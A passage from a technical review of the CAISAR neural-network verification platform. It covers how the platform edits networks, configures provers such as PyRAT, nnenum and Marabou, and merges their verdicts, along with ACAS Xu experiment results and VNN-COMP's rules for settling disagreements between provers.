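| 4 | Valid | 45 | 20,464 | 455 |
| 5 | Valid | 47 | 19,300 | 411 |
| 6 | Valid | 43 | 20,546 | 478 |
| 7 | Valid | 48 | 19,802 | 413 |
| 8 | Invalid | 43 | 20,111 | 468 |
| 9 | Valid | 42 | 20,957 | 499 |

The verdicts agree on all ten images. This is useful evidence for the conversion, since SAVer does not use the NIR and the ten cases include two failures. But the comparison covers only one model with the simplest kernel. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the package of code and data for repeating the experiments, includes 100 images, but the script uses ten by default.

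In total, PyRAT took about 452 times as long as SAVer, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than to the roughly two that Alberti and colleagues report. PyRAT's times vary little, from 18.6 to 22.0 seconds, and do not depend on the verdict, so most of that time is probably fixed overhead, such as starting the programs and loading the model.

The problem is not hard with a linear kernel, because each pairwise comparison reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the result can fall by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the correct digit still wins all nine of its comparisons after the largest possible fall, no other digit can win more than eight, so the SVM is robust. A program can check this almost instantly. CAISAR's route is slower, but it can also check properties other than robustness.

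### Operators, flattened tensors and chained networks

Editing a network can add operators that a prover may reject. Marabou's main program does not support Concat, so it failed on every edited ACAS Xu network. Alberti and colleagues instead used Marabou's Python interface, which accepts more operators.

CAISAR can sometimes replace one operator with another. Multiplying the vector (x₀, x₁, e) by the row (0, 1, 0) gives x₁, so a matrix multiplication can replace Gather. In principle, the same idea would work for Concat, because (a, b) equals a·(1, 0) + b·(0, 1). Other operators have no such substitute. CAISAR could use ONNX's If operator to translate a specification that treats two cases differently, but few provers accept If, so each case would often need a separate query. Alberti and colleagues therefore limit the translation to simple arithmetic.

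Flattening adds a less obvious overhead. Provers are fastest when they can process a whole tensor at once, but CAISAR treats each element of the input as a separate variable. For an image with 784 pixels, the rules in Bobot's version produce 784 Gather nodes, followed by a Concat and a Reshape that reassemble the same image. The prover has to process all these nodes, although they calculate nothing new. Version 4.0 handles vectors better, but Alberti and colleagues still list flattening as a source of overhead. They also regard it as an open question how much of a specification should go into the network.

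Their experiment with two chained networks shows how hard the resulting problems can be. The first network receives a dataset input with a small change to each element, and its output becomes the input of the second. The property is that the second network still chooses the correct label. The published specification allows each element to change by up to 0.125, although the accompanying text gives 0.01.

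With a one-hour limit, nnenum and PyRAT both timed out. Marabou, through its Python interface, returned Invalid. Alberti and colleagues write that it most likely found a counterexample, so they do not seem to have confirmed one. Any counterexample it found could be false, because the same interface returned false counterexamples for some of the edited ACAS Xu networks. A user could check this by running the two original networks on Marabou's counterexample, one after the other, and looking at the final label.

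The experiment shows that CAISAR can express the property and produce files that three provers can read, but it does not show that any of them can prove such a property, even for small networks.

### The verified file and the deployed file

Roy and colleagues object that a merged file is not the deployed one and that it keeps provers from sharing results between copies of a network. Both objections apply to nn3, which exists only for the proof and would not be installed in a product. CAISAR creates it by reading the original files into the NIR and writing a new ONNX file. According to source code on OCaml's package site, it also adds a note that the file comes from the NIR. An error in reading or writing could change what the network computes. This risk is real, since the release notes for version 5.0 mention a fixed bug in the conversion from NNet to ONNX.

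For the second objection, suppose that x₀ and x₁ both lie between 0 and 1. Every number inside nn1 then has the same range in both copies, so a prover would need to calculate the ranges only once. In nn3, however, the copies are two groups of nodes in a larger graph. A prover could detect that they have the same weights, but only by searching for the repetition. More computation is wasted for global robustness, where the entire problem consists of two copies of one network.

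CAISAR's developers can reply that many provers could not check the property at all unless the network was edited. More provers support ONNX operators than support complicated specifications, so moving a calculation from the specification into the network lets users run existing provers unmodified, without waiting for each prover's developers to add support for several networks.

*Artifact for CAV submission 169* includes changes to two of the provers used in the experiments, and its documentation says this "somewhat contradicts" the claim that existing provers work without modification. One change lets Marabou's Python interface accept inputs with different shapes. The other lets nnenum accept a graph that uses its input more than once, as an edited graph does when several Gather nodes read from the same vector. Both changes affect how the provers read a network, not how they search for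 a proof. The developers planned to propose them to the provers' maintainers.

The objection about the deployed file is more serious, because sharing bounds affects only speed. After an Invalid verdict, the user can run the original networks on the counterexample without relying on the edited file. A Valid verdict, however, depends on the editing being correct. To test the editing, users can export the new network with the option `--onnx-out-dir`, run it and the originals on many inputs and compare the results. Agreement would make a gross error unlikely, but it would not prove that the files are equivalent.

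CAISAR's code checks whether a goal requires a new network before creating one, so an ordinary robustness goal should leave the original file unchanged. For some other goals, there is no single deployed file to check. A system with two chained networks has two files and some code that connects them, and the finished product does not run a comparison between an original network and its quantised version. In these cases, either the platform or the prover has to combine the networks for the proof.

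### The same property in VNN-LIB 2.0

VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves this to the prover. Suppose that x₀ and x₁ lie between 0 and 1, and e lies between −0.2 and 0.2. After the line with the version number, the query for Alberti and colleagues' example is:

```
(declare-network p
  (declare-input X0 float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y0 float32 [1]))
(declare-network q
  (equal-to p)
  (declare-input X1 float32 [1])
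  (declare-output Y1 float32 [1]))
(declare-network r
  (declare-input Z float32 [2])
  (declare-output W float32 [1]))

(assert (>= X0[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X0[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X1[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X1[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= (- Z[1] X1[0]) -0.2))
(assert (<= (- Z[1] X1[0]) 0.2))
(assert (== Z[0] Y1[0]))
(assert (<= (+ W[0] Y0[0]) 0.0))
```

When starting the prover, the user links p and q to the file for nn1, and r to the file for nn2. The first four assertions bound x₀ and x₁. In VNN-LIB 2.0 every variable must belong to a network, so e can't be declared as a separate variable. But nn2's second input is x₁ + e, so e equals that input minus x₁, and the next two assertions bound this difference. The seventh assertion passes nn1's output to nn2, and the last negates the property.

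The earlier counterexample satisfies the query. With x₀ = 0.3 and x₁ = 0.9, nn1 outputs 0 and 0.8. The input of nn2 is (0.8, 0.7), the difference 0.7 − 0.9 is −0.2, and nn2 returns 0, so the sum in the last assertion is 0, as required.

The query needs no new ONNX file and no Gather, Concat or extra Add nodes. The prover reads the deployed files, and "equal-to" marks p and q as the same network, so the prover can reuse its bounds. But the prover has more work to do. For example, the query gives no direct limits for Z[0], so the prover must first work out the possible outputs of q. The prover's developers might well merge the three graphs internally, and a bug in that step would be as harmful as one in CAISAR.

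Users could handle normalisation similarly by putting the formula in a separate small ONNX file, declaring it as another network with inputs in feet and feet per second, and asserting that its outputs equal the ACAS Xu network's inputs. This would leave the ACAS Xu file unchanged. If the aircraft's software ran the same normalisation file, the proof would also cover the deployed normalisation, which CAISAR's current method cannot do.

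CAISAR's editing is still needed with the new format. SVMs still have to be converted to ONNX, and a prover can comply with VNN-LIB 2.0 while accepting only one network per query, in which case someone has to build nn3.

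## Sending one specification to several provers

After CAISAR interprets a goal and, where necessary, edits the network, it finds a prover on the user's computer, writes the query in the prover's format, runs the prover with suitable options and reads the result. It uses Why3 for these steps, and most of the differences between provers are in plain configuration files that anyone can inspect.

### Finding and starting a prover

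Users install the provers themselves and then run `caisar config --detect`. According to CAISAR's source code, this command gives Why3 a file with a record for each prover, and Why3 looks for the programs and notes their locations and versions. A record contains the program's name, the option that makes it print its version, the supported version and a template for the command that starts it. Girard (2022), in *[config] Added a PyRAT config for solving ACAS problems*, added a record for PyRAT with this template:

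```
%e -mp %{nnet-onnx} -pp %f --timeout %t --domain zono --split --scorer coef
```

CAISAR replaces `%e` with the program, `%{nnet-onnx}` with the network's file, `%f` with the file that holds the query and `%t` with the time limit. For the first ACAS Xu network and a limit of two minutes, the command would look like this:

```
pyrat.py -mp ACAS_1_1.onnx -pp query.txt --timeout 120
  --domain zono --split --scorer coef
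```

The record also names a driver, a file that lists the WhyML theories the prover supports and specifies how Why3 should interpret the prover's output. Separate OCaml code, the printer, writes the query. According to Girard-Satabin and colleagues, a developer adds a prover by writing a driver and a record, and a new printer if no existing one is suitable. For example, nnenum and α,β-CROWN share the printer for VNN-LIB. An assessor has to trust the driver as well as the prover, because a mistake in the driver could turn an Unknown into a Valid.

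CAISAR detects installed provers by what they print about themselves. Girard-Satabin, in *Merge branch 'feature/varasse/maraboupy' into 'master'*, added a connection to maraboupy, Marabou's Python interface, and tested it with a short stand-in script that prints "Maraboupy version 2.0.0" when asked for its version and otherwise returns Unknown. CAISAR lists the script as an installed prover, so the recorded version number is weak evidence of which program produced a verdict.

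The user chooses one prover per run, so trying three provers takes three commands with the same specification. Girard (2023), in *[doc] Documented command line options*, gives default limits of 20 seconds and 4,000 MB of memory. The time limit applies to each query, so a goal that CAISAR splits into eight queries can take up to eight times the limit.

A template can also fail to pass the time limit to the prover. The first template for maraboupy left out `%t`, and the script it called defaulted to ten seconds, so it would have stopped Marabou after ten seconds even if the user had allowed an hour. The developers must have changed this since, because maraboupy later completed proofs that took longer than that. CAISAR has supported time limits in nnenum only since version 4.0.

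### Alternative configurations

The last part of Girard's template sets PyRAT's search options. `--domain zono` selects zonotopes, shapes that record how the numbers inside a network depend on shared inputs. In the tiny network at (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, plain ranges for A and B overlap, but a zonotope records that both scores contain the same x₁. The x₁ terms cancel in A − B, leaving 2x₂ − 0.45, so PyRAT could prove the property without cutting the square. `--split` allows cutting when the shapes are too loose, and `--scorer coef` sets the rule for choosing which input to cut.

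The best options depend on the problem, so CAISAR can store several configurations of the same prover, which users select with `--prover-altern`. Girard's record is the "ACAS" alternative for PyRAT. α,β-CROWN also has one with that name. These are four of the PyRAT configurations that have appeared in CAISAR's source code:

| Configuration | Shapes | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| For VNN-LIB queries | Zonotopes and polytopes | `--split` |
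| ACAS | Zonotopes | `--split --scorer coef` |
| ACASd, for physical units | Zonotopes | `--split --scorer coef --initial` |
| arithmetic | Polytopes and zonotopes | `--split --scorer coef --initial --allow_smaller_size --booster always` |

The "arithmetic" configuration accompanies an example network that learns to compute x₀ − x₁ − x₂. The goal is that the network's output exceeds the true value by no more than 0.5 when each input is between −5 and 5. It doesn't limit how far the output can fall below the true value, so a network that always returned −1,000 would also satisfy it.

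Writing configurations like these requires knowing the prover well. Version 5.0 added a simpler control, the `prover-precision` option, which according to Girard-Satabin and colleagues adjusts the trade-off between precision and speed for every supported prover. In bound propagation, more precise shapes take longer to compute but need fewer cuts, so neither extreme is always faster. If a prover is sound at every setting, lowering the precision may turn a proof into an Unknown or a Timeout, but it cannot make the prover report a false property as Valid.

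Users still have to choose the prover. Alberti and colleagues are working on heuristics that would use records of earlier runs to suggest a prover and a configuration for similar properties and networks.

### Provers and a testing tool

CAISAR's supported tools fall into four groups:

| Kind | Tools |
|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation | PyRAT; nnenum, which also uses linear programming; SAVer, for support vector machines |
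| Branch and bound | α,β-CROWN |
| SMT | Marabou, which specialises in networks; general solvers such as Alt-Ergo, cvc5, Z3 and Colibri |
| Testing | AIMOS |

The first two groups overlap. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes α,β-CROWN's bounds as mathematically equivalent to polytopes, one of the shapes used in abstract interpretation, and PyRAT also splits the input range. Agreement between these two provers therefore provides less independent confirmation of a result than agreement between either of them and Marabou.

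AIMOS performs metamorphic testing and does not prove properties. It transforms each input in a dataset and checks whether the network's output responds as expected. CAISAR's test suite contains an AIMOS goal that names a data file, a network and a transformation called `reluplex_rotation`. The configuration that CAISAR sends to AIMOS contains no range of inputs, but CAISAR reports the result as "Goal G: Valid", the same wording it uses for a proof.

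According to CAISAR's manual, some of its "provers" do not directly provide a logical proof. In the tiny network, for example, a test that raises and lowers x₁ by 0.2 from the point (0.6, 0.4) finds that A wins both times, but it does not cover (0.6, 0.2), where B wins. Readers of a verification report therefore need the name of the tool next to every Valid result.

### One goal becomes two PyRAT tasks

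Another early test in CAISAR's suite shows what the printer for PyRAT does. The goal concerns a network with five inputs. It requires x₀ to lie between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.375 and 0.75, and x₁ to lie between 0.5 and 1, with the end points included in every case. CAISAR turns this goal into two tasks:

| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.0 < x0, x0 < 0.5 | 0.375 < x0, x0 < 0.75 |
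| Second input | 0.5 < x1, x1 < 1.0 | the same |
| Requirement | (0.0 < y0 or 0.5 < y0) and 0.0 < y1 and y1 < 0.5 | the same |

The split is correct because "(P₁ or P₂) implies Q" means the same as "P₁ implies Q, and P₂ implies Q". CAISAR doesn't split an "or" in the requirement, since PyRAT accepts one there. PyRAT receives the requirement itself, but Bobot, in *[Marabou] Negate the goal*, changed CAISAR to send Marabou its negation.

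The goal allows x₀ to equal 0, but the task contains the strict inequality 0.0 < x0. If PyRAT treated it as strict, its proof would leave out the edges of the input range. The two tasks cover some of each other's edges, since 0.5 lies inside the second task's range for x₀ and 0.375 lies inside the first's, but neither would cover x₀ = 0 or x₁ = 1.

The edges often make no difference. A ReLU network is continuous, so if a score is at most 1,500 everywhere inside a box, it is also at most 1,500 on the edge. They can matter for a strict requirement, such as 0 < y₀ in this test, because the score could be positive everywhere inside the box and exactly zero on the edge.

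Strict inequalities would cause a bigger problem for conditions that fix an input to one value. ACAS Xu property 4 sets the intruder's relative heading, x, to 0, which CAISAR's specification expresses as "at least 0 and at most 0". This would become 0 < x < 0, which no number satisfies, so a Valid verdict would be vacuous.

It is unclear how PyRAT interprets "<" and whether CAISAR's current printer still writes it. In the ACAS Xu experiment below, PyRAT took 25 seconds to prove property 4 in one form and ran out of time in the other, which would be strange if the set of inputs were empty. This suggests that either PyRAT treats "<" as "at most" for inputs or the developers had changed the printer by then. If PyRAT also treats "<" as "at most" in requirements, it could accept a score of exactly 0 where the goal demands a positive one.

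### Three kinds of arithmetic

In an ACAS Xu proof, the specification uses 64-bit numbers, the network uses 32-bit numbers, and most provers use real numbers. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) warn that rounding can make verification unreliable, since even 0.1 has no exact floating-point form.

Suppose a property covers inputs up to 0.1. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.1000000015, slightly above that limit. A program that rounds a sensor reading of 0.1 to 32 bits would give the network an input just outside the verified range. The same mismatch could produce a false counterexample if a prover accepts an input that is within the limits only after rounding.

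Graph editing also adds rounding. In an earlier version of CAISAR's code, the editor by default replaced division by a constant with multiplication by its reciprocal, because more provers support matrix multiplication than division. Dividing by 1,100 is the same as multiplying by 1/1,100 on real numbers, but the results may differ in the last digit in floating point because 1/1,100 has to be rounded first.

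The specification itself contained a larger discrepancy. The ACAS Xu networks' normalisation subtracts a mean distance of 19,791.091 feet, but that version of CAISAR's specification subtracted 19,791. As a result, a proof of property 1 would not cover distances up to about an inch above the lower limit.

General SMT solvers can reason about floating-point numbers directly. In a test for cvc5, CAISAR encodes a network with three inputs, two hidden nodes and two outputs as a formula that specifies the rounding of every addition and multiplication. Including the general definitions that Why3 adds, the query is more than 200 lines long, and the expected result is Unknown. The formula uses 64-bit operations, but the last 29 bits of each weight are zero, as they would be for 32-bit weights. Even a proof would therefore apply to a 64-bit version of the network.

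The formula also appears to contain an error. Both hidden nodes use the same three input weights, and both outputs use the same two hidden-node weights, although the biases differ. This would be unusual for a real network, so the translation may have used one node's weights for both nodes in each layer. The test would not catch such an error because it stores this formula as the correct output. A reviewer could check for this by comparing the formula's weights with those in the ONNX file.

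### The ACAS Xu experiment

Alberti and colleagues used ACAS Xu to compare provers on the same goals and measure the effect of putting normalisation into the network. Each of the ten properties has two forms, both with limits in physical units. In the normalised form, the unknown is the network's input, which the specification converts to feet and radians only to check the limits. In the physical form, the unknown is in physical units, so CAISAR has to add the conversion to the network. Property 1 rescales the network's score in both forms.

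The table gives the results from the version of the paper submitted to the CAV conference. Times are in seconds, averaged over three runs. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* sets limits of 120 seconds and 8 GB. It uses the first ACAS Xu network for properties 1 to 6 and a different network for each of the other four properties. PyRAT runs with the "ACAS" configuration on normalised inputs and "ACASd" on physical ones.

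| Property | nnenum, normalised | nnenum, physical | maraboupy, normalised | maraboupy, physical | PyRAT, normalised | PyRAT, physical |
|---:|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 Valid | 4.00 Valid | 5.67 Valid | 123.00 Timeout | 8.00 Valid | 10.33 Valid |
| 2 | 4.00 Valid | 4.00 Valid | 25.33 Valid | 123.00 Timeout | 17.67 Valid | 51.33 Valid |
| 3 | 4.00 Valid | 4.33 Valid | 123.00 Timeout | 123.00 Timeout | 126.00 Timeout | 126.00 Timeout |
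| 4 | 4.00 Valid | 4.00 Valid | 35.67 Valid | 3.00 Invalid | 25.00 Valid | 126.00 Timeout |
| 5 | 4.00 Valid | 5.00 Valid | 90.67 Valid | 5.00 Invalid | 126.00 Timeout | 126.00 Timeout |
| 6 | 7.00 Valid | 14.67 crash | 550.67 Timeout | 965.33 Timeout | 151.67 Valid | 248.33 Timeout |
| 7 | 4.00 Invalid | 4.00 crash | 244.00 Timeout | 244.00 Timeout | 126.00 Timeout | 126.00 Timeout |
| 8 | 4.00 Invalid | 4.00 Invalid | 1,808.00 Invalid | 1,928.00 Timeout | 126.00 Timeout | 126.00 Timeout |
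| 9 | 5.00 Valid | 9.00 Valid | 215.67 Valid | 5.00 Invalid | 57.67 Valid | 126.00 Timeout |
| 10 | 4.00 Valid | 5.00 Valid | 146.00 Invalid | 125.00 Invalid | 12.00 Valid | 126.00 Timeout |

The version published at iFM has slightly different times and adds a fourth back end, Marabou's main program, which rejects all the edited networks.

**Splitting and time limits.** Some of the timeouts lasted far longer than 120 seconds because CAISAR had split the goal. Property 6 covers two ranges of angles and requires clear of conflict to score no higher than any of its four rivals, which makes eight queries for maraboupy. Property 7 forbids two advisories from having the lowest score, which makes two. Property 8 requires one of two advisories to have the lowest score. A violation must include a lower-scoring rival for each of them, so there are 4 × 4 combinations. PyRAT accepts "and" and "or" in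 the requirement, so only the two ranges of angles in property 6 need separate queries. These counts closely predict the timeouts on physical inputs:

| Property | maraboupy: predicted | maraboupy: measured | PyRAT: predicted | PyRAT: measured |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 8 × 120 = 960 | 965 | 2 × 120 = 240 | 248 |
| 7 | 2 × 120 = 240 | 244 | 120 | 126 |
| 8 | 16 × 120 = 1,920 | 1,928 | 120 | 126 |

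maraboupy took 1,808 seconds on normalised property 8, which is consistent with 15 timeouts and one quick counterexample. That counterexample was enough to refute the property, but CAISAR ran all the queries. nnenum refuted the property in four seconds.

PyRAT proved six properties on normalised inputs but only two on physical inputs, while maraboupy went from five to none. The two forms are equivalent on real numbers, so the properties remained true but were harder to prove. The additional nodes are one reason, and the scale of the inputs may be another, at least for a prover that splits the widest input range first. On the network's scale, a distance range of 5,000 feet is about 0.08 wide and a full circle is 1 wide, so such a prover would split the angle. In physical units, the widths are 5,000 feet and 6.28 radians, so it would keep splitting the distance. PyRAT's configuration also changed,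 so its results do not isolate the effect of the edited network.

nnenum was much less affected. It settled all ten properties on normalised inputs and eight on physical ones, and crashed on the other two, properties 6 and 7. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* instead lists crashes on properties 2 and 6, so the problem may vary between versions or machines. It also explains that CAISAR reports these crashes as Unknown. Users could easily mistake that for a sign that nnenum's bounds were too loose, and waste time on a more precise setting.

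**False counterexamples.** More worryingly, maraboupy proved properties 4, 5 and 9 on normalised inputs but returned counterexamples to them on physical inputs, where nnenum again proved all three. Alberti and colleagues write that there should be no counterexamples. They suspect that the mismatch between 64-bit specifications and 32-bit networks is the cause, but say that this needs further investigation.

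Precision alone may not explain these counterexamples. maraboupy found them in three to five seconds, which is surprisingly fast for inputs that violate a property only through a tiny rounding error. A mistake in reading the edited network would also explain them, and the developers' change to how maraboupy handles input shapes could have introduced one.

The normalised form of property 10 needs no normalisation nodes, yet maraboupy returned Invalid there too, while nnenum and PyRAT proved the property. In the iFM version, maraboupy's result on this property also conflicts with that of Marabou's main program, which is surprising because both back ends use the same solver. In the connection that Girard-Satabin merged, Python code reads the network and saves the complete problem to a file, which Marabou's main program then solves. When CAISAR calls Marabou directly, the main program reads the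 network with C++ code, and CAISAR also turns on the option to divide the search into parts. The conflict could therefore come from differences in how the network is read, in the search options or in the versions.

Marabou's *Issues* page lists two earlier reports by Daggitt, from May 2023 and February 2024, of differences between the Python and C++ readers. These reports concern networks with constant outputs and with max-pooling. The ACAS Xu networks have neither, so the reports do not explain the conflict on property 10. That conflict led to a new bug report, but it is unclear whether Marabou's developers have found the cause.

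## Combining verdicts and settling disagreements

On ACAS Xu property 10, nnenum and PyRAT returned Valid, while Marabou's Python interface, maraboupy, returned Invalid. CAISAR merges one prover's results for the parts of a goal, but users have to compare different provers and resolve such conflicts themselves. The two tasks need different rules because a goal split into parts holds only if every part does, whereas a goal checked by several provers needs only one correct proof.

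### Merging the parts of a goal

Suppose CAISAR splits a goal into eight queries. If one query has a genuine counterexample, the goal is false, whatever the results of the other seven. The natural rule is therefore that the goal is Invalid if any query is Invalid, and Valid only if all eight are Valid.

An early version of CAISAR's source code, probably from 2023, uses a simpler rule. It goes through the answers in order, skips each Valid and keeps the first answer of any other kind. The result can therefore depend on the order of the queries:

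| First query | Second query | Early CAISAR rule | Any Invalid decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Valid | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Invalid | Timeout | Invalid | Invalid |
| Timeout | Invalid | Timeout | Invalid |

The early rule never marks an unproved goal Valid, but it can hide a counterexample. A user who sees Timeout may rerun the goal overnight, although the prover has already refuted it. The early code also returns only the merged answer for an ordinary goal, so Timeout could mean that one of eight queries ran out of time or that all eight did. If users could see which queries were unfinished, they could rerun only those.

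CAISAR may have dropped this rule since. In the ACAS Xu experiment, CAISAR reported Invalid on normalised property 8, where maraboupy seems to have timed out on 15 queries and found one counterexample. The early rule would give Invalid only if the counterexample came from the first of the 16 queries. If it did, a platform that stopped at the first counterexample would have finished in seconds instead of half an hour.

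Why3 has a case where Valid should take priority instead. A prover running in Why3's incremental mode can return a list of answers. *Answer "Valid" should always have priority over other answers of provers*, an issue report on the Why3 code site hosted by the French computing institute Inria, proposes that Why3 choose Valid whenever it occurs in the list. This makes sense if all the answers concern the same question. Applying the rule to the parts of a goal would be unsound, because the platform would report Valid after proving only one part of eight.

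### One goal, several provers

In 2022, CAISAR's developers hoped that showing users the results of several techniques would increase their confidence in a system. They also pointed to research that combines techniques within one analysis, for example by using an exact solver to tighten the bounds from a faster method.

According to OCaml's page, however, users of CAISAR 5.0 still run one prover at a time. The interface that other code uses to call the verification component, defined in *verification.mli*, also takes one prover and returns one answer for each goal. But a short script could run three provers on the same specification and collect the answers, because CAISAR can exchange requests and results in JSON, a structured text format, and has a Python interface called caisarpy.

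The script would still need a rule for combining them. Majority voting is unsuitable, since one genuine counterexample refutes a property even if ten provers return Valid. A better rule starts by replaying each counterexample, which means running the network on that input and checking the output:

| Does any prover return Valid? | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Undecided |
| No | Fails the replay | Undecided |
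| No | Passes the replay | Invalid |
| Yes | None | Valid |
| Yes | Fails the replay | Valid, if the failure does not point to a translation error |
| Yes | Passes the replay | Invalid, and the proof was wrong |

In the table, a prover that returns Valid is assumed to be sound unless a counterexample shows otherwise. A Valid from AIMOS would not count because AIMOS is a testing tool.

On the normalised form of property 7, nnenum returned Invalid and the other two provers timed out, so the property is false if nnenum's counterexample passes the replay. On the form in physical units, nnenum crashed and the others timed out again, which leaves that form undecided. A user can still convert the normalised counterexample to physical units by reversing the normalisation. If the converted input violates the property, it refutes the physical form too, and no prover has to run again.

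On property 10, the result under the rule in the table depends on maraboupy's counterexample, although a vote would give Valid by two to one. If the counterexample passes the replay, the property is false, and nnenum and PyRAT each made a mistake or received a wrong query. If it fails, the two proofs may stand, but the user should first find out why it failed.

To find the cause of a disagreement, the user can replay the counterexample once on the exact network and query that the prover received, and once on the original network and specification. If the input violates the query but not the original property, the translation is wrong. Other provers that received the same translation also solved the wrong problem, so their Valid answers do not establish the original property. If the input violates neither, the likely cause is a bug or rounding error in the one prover, and the other proofs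 are unaffected.

CAISAR makes disagreements between provers harder to settle than they need to be. Its result type in *verification.mli* has no dedicated field for a counterexample, only optional text, so users may have to find the counterexample in the prover's own output.

### When one result depends on another

Provers can also share the work on a proof. Frama-C, CEA-List's platform for C programs, has long had a method for this, which Correnson and Signoles explain in *Combining Analyses for C Program Verification* (2012).

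Their example program adds the numbers from 1 to 10 and stores the total, 55, in a variable n. It then fills the first n places of an array with results from a function f. The user wants to prove that all n results have a property that the specification of f guarantees. Frama-C has two suitable analysers. Value computes the possible values of each variable by abstract interpretation, and Wp turns the program and its specification into logical formulas for provers such as Alt-Ergo.

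Wp proves the claim about the array only if it assumes that the loop counter stays between 0 and n. It cannot prove this assumption because, in its analysis, n is not known to be at least 0 when the loop starts. Value can prove the assumption if the user chooses a precise enough setting, since it then finds that n is 55. Together, the analysers prove everything except the specification of f, which the user has accepted without proof.

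To reach this conclusion automatically, Frama-C stores each analyser's answer (True, False or Dont_know) together with its assumptions and the analyser's settings. An algorithm then works out the status of the assumptions, the assumptions behind those, and so on. For an answer of True, there are three possibilities:

| Status of the assumptions | Status of the property | Label shown to the user |
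|---|---|---|
| All Valid | Valid | Valid |
| At least one Unknown, none Invalid | Unknown | Locally valid |
| At least one Invalid | Unknown | Valid but irrelevant |

A false assumption does not make the property false. It only means that the proof does not apply.

If the stored answers lead to both Valid and Invalid, the status is Inconsistent. This means that an analyser is unsound or the user's axioms contradict each other. Correnson and Signoles prove that the algorithm's conclusions are correct if the analysers are. They also report its use on 50,000 lines of code representative of safety software in nuclear power plants. Frama-C's documentation still lists a status for properties that are valid under unproved assumptions, and for each fully proved property it records which analysers contributed to the proof.

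CAISAR returns a separate answer for each goal and does not track assumptions, though doing so could help with chained networks. In the earlier example, the output of nn1(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) becomes the input a of nn2(a, b) = max(0, b − a). The user wants the final output to be at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1 and b is between 1.5 and 2. One prover could show that a is never more than 1, and another that nn2's output is at least 0.5 whenever a is at most 1. Together, these results prove the property without either prover having to analyse both networks. If a and b depended on the same input, this split could fail to prove a true property because it ignores that dependence.

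CAISAR could not use Frama-C's algorithm unchanged. In a C program with a loop, the proofs of two claims may each rely on the other claim, because each needs it to hold only at earlier steps. The algorithm accepts this as a proof by induction. A network that runs once has no earlier steps, so the same pattern would be circular, and CAISAR would have to reject it.

### How VNN-COMP settles disagreements

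VNN-COMP's organisers have to settle many conflicts between provers, usually without knowing the right answer in advance. Their rule is that a tool reporting a violation must supply a counterexample. The organisers run the network on that input with ONNX Runtime, a common program for executing ONNX files, and ignore any output values the tool reported. If the counterexample is genuine, every tool that reported the property as proved gets the penalty for an incorrect result.

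With 10 points for a correct result and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one, one mistake cancels 15 correct results. A tool that guesses, and is right with probability p, scores an average of 10p − 150(1 − p) points per guess, which is positive when p is above 93.75%. The penalty therefore discourages unreliable guesses, but a tool that is right 95% of the time still gains by guessing.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They attribute this to floating-point rounding, which may differ if, for example, machines add up a long sum in different orders. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if it came within 0.000001 of violating the property.

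Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the property being checked. A property can be true as written but false once the limits are slightly looser, so a correct proof and an accepted counterexample can coexist. For 2026, they required the input to satisfy the specification exactly and allowed a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output only. A counterexample that needs this tolerance earns full points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that proved the property.

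This can happen with the tiny network at the point (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.174975. A's lead is smallest where x₂ takes its lowest permitted value, 0.225025. The lead there is 2 × 0.225025 − 0.45 = 0.00005, so A is ahead everywhere in the square and the property is true. If one prover returns Valid and another offers an input with x₂ = 0.225025 as a counterexample, both receive 10 points, because A leads by less than 0.0001 at that input.

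That is a reasonable way to score a competition, but a platform's user needs a single answer. For that user, a counterexample that holds only within a tolerance does not refute the property. It does show that the margin is tiny, and an engineer may care more about that than about whether the property is strictly true.

Some borderline cases remain even without a tolerance, because ONNX Runtime also rounds results. If A's smallest lead were 0.00000001, rounding could turn it into a tie. The query counts a tie as a violation, so the organisers would accept the counterexample and penalise a proof that is correct for real numbers. To make their decisions repeatable, they fix the versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python, and run the replay on a CPU. A different program or processor could still give another result. For a real product, the replay should also use the deployed software, since that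 is what has to behave correctly.

### Counting incorrect results

The competition reports list how many incorrect results each tool gave in the regular track. A dash means the tool does not appear in that year's final results.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
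| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

Three newcomers in 2026 (Bright, n2v and Vibecheck) had none.

These numbers include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's 955 is the clearest example, given the bug in its counterexamples.

In the 2025 figures, the number of results counted as incorrect depends on the tolerance. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed the tolerance, PyRAT's incorrect results rose by 2 and its accepted proofs fell by 2, from 1,074 to 1,072. The other tools' incorrect results also rose by as much as their accepted proofs fell: 12 for NeuralSAT, 18 for CORA, 19 for NNV and 382 for SobolBox. All the additional incorrect results were therefore Valid answers that the looser test reclassified. Some may be correct proofs of properties with very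 small margins.

A prover's record can also change from one year to the next, and a clean record on one set of networks is limited evidence about another. nnenum, the most successful prover in CAISAR's ACAS Xu experiment, had no incorrect results in 2025 but 58 in 2026. In between, its developers changed how it handles convolutions and added some support for residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the next layers. The new code may have introduced errors, but the benchmarks and the replay rule also changed. NeuralSAT went from 5 incorrect results to 94, even though both reports list the same version of its source code. The new benchmarks or rules probably caused that increase, unless the version listed in 2026 is out of date.

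### Valid answers that nobody refutes

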